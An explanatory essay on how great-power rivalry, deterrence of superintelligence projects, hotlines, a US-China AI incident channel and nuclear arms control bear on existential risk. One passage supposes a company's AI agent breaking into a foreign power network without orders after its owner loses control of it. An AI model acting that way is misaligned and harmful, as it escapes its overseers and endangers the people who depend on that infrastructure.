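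A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outside signs alone whether a country was using its computing power for civilian or military purposes. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to critics in 2025 that a leading AI project would still be difficult to hide, because it needs huge facilities and many employees, whom foreign spies can recruit or hack. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. But spies might report that a company was making fast progress without knowing whether it was months or years from superintelligence.

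Rivals would also have to know which step would provoke an attack. They would be threatening every large AI company if they drew the line at ordinary progress, and would act too late if they waited for finished superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors single out AI that improves itself with little human involvement as the most dangerous development, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without perfectly clear lines, as it did in the Cold War. That is reasonable, but AI already does part of the work of developing its successors. Its share of that work will probably rise gradually, and each government could set the limit just above the share it has already reached.

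The third objection is that sabotage could lead to war. A government might answer a missile strike on a data centre as it would a strike on any other part of its territory. Covert attacks carry less of that risk, but as Mueller notes, a victim may not know who was responsible, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening to respond. The victim could also blame the wrong country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also expect cyberattacks to make bombing unnecessary, though that would be true only if the cyberattacks worked.

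MAIM has a further weakness, which follows from Mueller's point about cheap attacks. Suppose sabotage would cut the chance that a bid for superintelligence succeeds from 40% to 10%. A state might still try if the companies involved earned enough from ordinary customers to pay for the attempt. Its rivals would then have to keep sabotaging it, which is a continuing conflict more than a stable peace.

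MAIM also requires data centres to stay vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it achieves less. Both approaches draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles from a first strike but agreed in 1972 to limit the defences of their cities. For AI the two aims conflict, because protection that would keep an ordinary project safe from attack would also let a bid for dominance go ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war altogether, in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

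MAIM is more plausible as a forecast of spying and minor sabotage than as a way to keep the peace. The threat of sabotage might make a government hesitate before openly racing to build superintelligence, but it is less likely to stop gradual commercial progress towards the same goal. Carrying out the threat by force could also start the war it is meant to prevent.

### How AI could make war less likely

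AI may also remove some causes of war. Kreps expects human-level AI to improve governments' predictions and reduce misunderstandings. If two rivals both trusted an accurate forecast, it could correct the overconfidence that keeps them from settling. Fearon doubts that AI could forecast great-power wars well, since there is so little data to test the forecasts against. States would also still have reasons to hide information about their weapons and plans, which a good forecast would need.

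Better inspections are more promising. Advanced chips can do only a limited number of calculations per second, and few companies can make them. Brundage therefore suggests that inspectors could work out how much computing power a country has and ask it to account for most of that power. A secret project would have to run on the rest. AI could help check the records, perhaps without giving away secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose AI inspectors that would examine confidential material and report only whether a state had broken the rules. Both governments would first have to trust that the inspector worked and that neither had tampered with it.

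AI might also make attacking less attractive. Fearon guesses that it will help defenders more than attackers on land, because attackers must cross open ground while AI finds and targets them. Powerful cyberweapons on both sides could have a similar effect, since a general who suspected that the enemy had hacked his computers would be less confident in a complicated invasion plan. If only one side had them, though, it might be more willing to attack.

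The risk of war depends heavily on which of AI's effects come first. Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to grow before AI tools are capable and trusted enough to help governments avoid war. A state can benefit from new weapons immediately, but a shared inspector or forecast helps only once its rival trusts it too. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could help the two governments start building that trust and quickly explain a mistake like the one about the ship.

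## What could reduce the danger, and is it the best place to work?

Most practical proposals for how a government could avoid a catastrophic war try either to prevent the misunderstandings that might start one or to limit the weapons that would make it so destructive. 80,000 Hours favours work on crisis management, on agreements about weapons of mass destruction, and on how each country controls its own weapons. None of this would stop a leader who understands the situation correctly and still prefers to fight.

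### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send and translate. Partly to save time, Khrushchev announced on public radio that he would withdraw his missiles. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. 80,000 Hours partly credits the economist Thomas Schelling's research on crisis communication for the link.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet government why American planes were flying towards the fighting. Nobody knows what Soviet commanders would have done without that message. We therefore can't count the wars that hotlines have prevented, and the evidence for hotlines consists of plausible stories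 like this one.

A hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officers have compared such links to seat belts that encourage people to drive faster. They suspect that if the United States were confident it could calm any incident, it would send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast. That could happen, but American patrols near China went on for decades without a reliable link, so this worry is a weak reason to refuse one.

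A hotline message also comes without proof. American officials did not believe what China told them about the cargo of the *Yinhe* in 1993 until an inspection confirmed it. They might also have doubted a call about the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded in 2026. Hotlines are most useful when the other side can quickly check what it is told, such as that an aircraft has strayed off course and is turning back.

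### The American-Chinese AI dialogue

The newest hotline is meant for AI. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

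Trump and Xi made the arrangement formal at a summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that each government published:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
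| Hotline | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. This difference in names matters less than it seems, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The American text therefore does not create a forum about AI that far exceeds human ability.

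Neither text limits what either country may build. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. A week later the next session was still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether it took place by the end of November.

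The channel could be valuable if, for example, an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company broke into an American power network without orders from Beijing. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick warning from China could correct that impression and help engineers stop the agent.

But the warning would also reveal that a Chinese company had lost control of its system, and how. The former American officials in Chow's article value the talks for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives China a good reason to say little. The agreement leaves room to withhold information, because it is not clear which incidents call for a warning or what a warning must contain, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments also have not said who will staff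 the channel.

The US and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details. The memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel, since their ships and aircraft already meet often in the South China Sea and around Taiwan.

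### What arms control has achieved

Arms control could make a war less destructive, and could also make war less likely if it removed the weapons that most tempt states to strike first. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by about four-fifths since 1986. A 1987 treaty eliminated nearly 2,700 American and Soviet missiles, and later treaties cut long-range weapons.

It is hard to say how much of the reduction in arsenals the treaties caused. Most of the cuts came as the Cold War was ending, when both governments wanted smaller arsenals anyway. The treaties probably still helped, because each side could cut its forces knowing what the other was doing. But arms control seems to work best when tension is already falling, which limits how much it can do when people need it most.

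A badly designed arms limit can increase the danger. In 1972 the superpowers froze the number of their long-range missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both fitted missiles with several warheads. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys. If every missile carries ten, one missile can destroy five, along with their 50 warheads. This makes striking first much more attractive, even though neither side has added a launcher.

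Inspections do not have to be perfect if a country is allowed many warheads. A country allowed 1,550 would gain little by hiding 50 more. If the limit were ten, a hidden stock of 50 would make it by far the strongest nuclear power. Very deep cuts therefore need much stricter inspections than modest ones. For biological weapons, even modest safety requires strict inspections, because one secret laboratory could start a pandemic.

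### After New START

The American-Russian treaty New START had been weakening for years before it expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed each country to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still respect the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. Those limits ended when the treaty expired.

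Either country can now load stored warheads onto missiles it already has, which is much faster than building new missiles. The greater danger may be that each country, having less information about the other, will plan for the worst.

Trump has said he wants a "new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. An equal limit near the American and Russian totals would not restrain China, and a freeze at present numbers would make its inferiority permanent. China has traditionally insisted that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

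Three-way parity is also harder than parity between two. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, in case it has to fight both, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If U, R and C are the three totals,

U = R + C and R = U, so C = 0

Both demands can be met only if China has no nuclear weapons. At least one country would have to accept fewer weapons than it wants, and it would do so more readily if it were sure its weapons could survive an attack.

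On 19 November Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind. In a joint statement, they promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders announced no arms-control talks and gave no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

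The three leaders also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed those words in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty on missiles. Russia and four other nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The statement is worth making, but it is very weak evidence of what states will do.

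More promisingly, Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's demand that the others cut first. The Arms Control Association notes the omission but reports no announced change of policy. Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him. If his account is accurate, China has at least begun to discuss terms.

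Political disputes could easily end this dialogue, as they ended earlier talks meant to keep such disputes from turning nuclear. China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Unofficial talks

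When governments stop talking, scientists, retired officials and scholars sometimes keep talking, which diplomats call Track II. 80,000 Hours credits these talks with contributing to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. Many Soviet officials had thought such defences were harmless, but at unofficial meetings American scientists argued that the other side would build more missiles to get through them.

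The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the usual example of success for unofficial meetings, but it should be read with caution. The superpowers had other reasons to limit missile defences, which were very expensive and did not work well. Hundreds of unofficial meetings have had no visible result, but they are cheap, and a government may need an idea from one of them years later.

Unofficial talks can mislead as well as inform. Chinese and Russian participants are rarely free to contradict their governments, and American ones may present their own hopes as their country's policy. A government could also use the meetings to spread a false message or collect secrets. Participants can reduce the risk of misleading others by reporting carefully whom they met and how close those people are to power.

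### Safer command of nuclear weapons

A country can make its own weapons less prone to accidents without anyone else's consent. In the 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code. It stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968, after one crashed in Greenland. These steps removed some ways for a war to begin.

The largest remaining danger comes from plans to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Suppose, hypothetically, that a convincing false alarm reaches a national leader once in 20 years, and that the leader has a 2% chance of launching in response. The chance of nuclear war would then be 0.1% each year, or about 10% over a century. A country that waited for proof of an explosion would eliminate this risk. If the attack were real, it might lose its land-based missiles, but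 its submarines could still retaliate.

Safety measures can backfire if they make a government doubt that it could retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that surviving officers could order a launch if an attack killed the leadership. Such a system takes some pressure off leaders to act on an uncertain warning, but it adds another way for a launch to go wrong. Taking missiles off alert can also be risky, because in a crisis each side might rush to put them back on alert and would see the other preparing for war.

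These objections affect how to design the measures more than whether to adopt them. For a country with secure submarines, giving its leaders more time to decide seems one of the safest ways to reduce the risk of accidental war.

### Better threat assessment

In the late 1950s, American analysts wrongly believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. 80,000 Hours says this mistake helped drive the early nuclear arms race. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful. By then the United States had already begun a large build-up, which gave Soviet leaders a good reason to build more missiles of their own.

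Accurate analysis can prevent only the wars and arms races that start from a false belief. American intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the government published the warnings, but Russia invaded anyway. Better intelligence can also increase the danger, because satellites used to count a rival's missiles can be used to target them.

Misunderstanding its rivals is unlikely to make a government safer. 80,000 Hours recommends training people to understand both how one great power makes policy and the language, history and politics of another. This is slow work, but it would help in almost any future crisis.

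### Does deterrence make war rarer but worse?

Some policies, most clearly nuclear deterrence, reduce the chance of war but increase the damage it would do. 80,000 Hours reports that some researchers think nuclear arsenals have made major wars less likely but smaller conflicts more likely, because states expect the small ones to stay small. Russia's arsenal has probably helped keep NATO out of the fighting in Ukraine. This may have prevented a great-power war, but it also made the invasion less risky for Russia.

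The risk of an existential catastrophe directly from war is

chance of a great-power war × chance that such a war becomes a catastrophe

Nuclear deterrence lowers existential risk only if it reduces the chance of a great-power war by a larger factor than it raises the chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world without nuclear weapons has a 60% chance of a great-power war this century, and that such a war has a 0.1% chance of being an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is then 0.06%. If nuclear weapons cut the chance of war to 20% but raise the chance that a war would be an existential catastrophe to 0.5%, the risk rises to 0.1%, even though war is only a third as likely. If they instead cut the chance of war to 10%, the risk falls to 0.05%.

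Nobody knows either factor well, and 80,000 Hours concludes that it is hard to say which effect is larger. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today may answer differently from someone who cares mostly about extinction, because preventing ordinary great-power wars saves many lives even if it makes a rare catastrophe more likely.

Governments can usually shrink their nuclear arsenals without giving them up entirely. Smaller arsenals would limit the famine that a nuclear war could cause, and a few hundred warheads that could survive an attack would probably deter an enemy almost as well as several thousand. Trump seemed to accept this in Shenzhen when he said of nuclear weapons, "You only need about ten". But a small arsenal is easier to destroy in one strike, so cuts are safest when the remaining weapons are well hidden. If AI makes submarines or mobile missiles easier to find, governments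 will be less willing to cut their arsenals.

### How crowded is the field?

Even if some measures would help, people who want to reduce existential risk might achieve more by working on other problems. Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale (how much harm is at stake), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). Great-power conflict scores well on scale but poorly on neglectedness and tractability.

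Clare estimated how many people already work on the issues that matter most. He assumed that 250,000 US government employees deal with matters related to great-power war and that 5% of their effort goes to the issues in his profile. He added another 10,000 people in universities and think tanks, with the same percentage:

5% × (250,000 + 10,000) = 13,000

Including other countries might double or triple the number. Clare compares it with an older estimate of about 400 people working on existential risk from AI, a field that has since grown.

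The 5% is a guess, and with 1% the total would be only 2,600. The count also includes people whose job is to help their own country prevail, which sometimes reduces the danger of war and sometimes increases it. Very few of the people counted work mainly on preventing a war that could end humanity. Many people work in the field overall, but some parts of it may have almost no one.

Having more people work on great-power conflict would help less if nobody knew what to recommend. Clare points out that international relations scholars disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works and whether trade and cultural contact make states more peaceful. For example, sending weapons to Taiwan might deter a Chinese attack or make one more likely. He therefore expects people in this field to do more good by improving particular decisions than by campaigning for a general policy. He also thinks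 carrying out policy is a bigger obstacle than research.

### When a shared cause is the better target

The main argument for working on great-power conflict is that it increases several dangers at once. Clare lists conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. But he guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount.

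He concludes that most people should work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective working on conflict. He probably reasons that conflict affects five risks but is ten times harder to reduce, so working on it does half as much good, and someone would have to be twice as good at it to compensate.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the five risks is 1% and a programme could cut any one of them by a twentieth, or 0.05 percentage points. The table shows how much the same programme would reduce risk, in percentage points, by reducing conflict instead.

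| Share of each risk that conflict causes | Equally hard | Twice as hard | Five times as hard | Ten times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

If conflict causes 40% of each of the five risks, working on conflict is better than working directly on one risk only if it is less than twice as hard. If it is ten times as hard, it achieves a fifth as much. Even if conflict were the only cause of all five risks, working on it would have to be less than five times as hard. Clare's figure of "two or three times" is therefore generous to work on conflict, since nobody thinks conflict is the only cause of the danger from AI or engineered diseases.

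The risks differ in size, though, which changes the answer. Ord attributed about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk to great-power conflict, using his measure of a risk factor. In *The Precipice* he put the risk this century at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. Conflict's contribution is about a sixth of the risk from AI, half the risk from pandemics and 17 times the risk from nuclear war. If conflict is ten times harder to reduce, working on it achieves about a sixtieth as much as working on AI and a twentieth as much as working on pandemics, but still 1.7 times as much as working on nuclear war alone.

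These ratios are only as reliable as Ord's estimates. They suggest that an expert on nuclear weapons should seriously consider working on broader relations between the great powers, while someone who can already help make AI safer has little reason to switch to it.

The factor of ten is the weakest number in the comparison. Clare calls the calculation very rough and says he could easily be wrong. The factor is also an average over very different tasks. Ending the rivalry between the United States and China may be a thousand times harder than improving a laboratory's safety. Persuading the two governments to define an AI incident might be no harder, though it would reduce the danger of conflict by much less.

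### Does some easing have to come first?

The comparison assumes that people can make progress on AI and biological risk while the rivalry continues. Rivalry has blocked such work before. In 2022 China withdrew from climate negotiations with the United States in protest over Taiwan, and Russian delegates reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion of Ukraine. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps said that the United States and China both want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because they believe AI helps them compete.

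If that is right, safety researchers might produce excellent methods that no government will require, because its rival might not use them. Tensions would have to ease somewhat before governments could reach an effective agreement.

States have often cooperated on one danger while competing in other areas. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first arms-control agreements on long-range missiles in 1972, during the Vietnam War. The United States and China set up their AI dialogue while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. The newest restriction took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The AI talks have produced little so far, but they show that governments do not need friendly relations to start talking.

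Easing tension matters more when an agreement is very unlikely without it. Suppose that inspections of AI projects would cut existential risk by one percentage point, and that the chance of agreeing on them is 10% now but would be 40% if tension were low. Lowering tension would then reduce expected risk by 0.3 points, and a programme with a 1% chance of doing so would reduce it by 0.003 points. If the same people could instead design better inspections and raise the chance of agreement from 10% to 11%, they would reduce it by 0.01 points, about three times as much. Working on tension first would be better only if it had more than about a 3% chance of success, or if direct work could barely improve the odds of agreement.

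Much valuable work also doesn't require the great powers to agree. A vaccine protects people whether or not those states trust each other, and a method that makes AI easier to control is useful to any company that adopts it. The case for easing tension first is strongest for treaties and shared limits on how fast AI develops, and weak for technical research.

Clare says that people who understand both international relations and AI, biological or nuclear risk are badly needed, and he particularly recommends work on AI policy between the United States and China. The AI channel is an immediate example of useful work that draws on both fields. Someone has to decide which incidents justify a warning, what the warning should include without revealing how to exploit the failure, and who will be on duty in Washington and Beijing to receive it at any hour.
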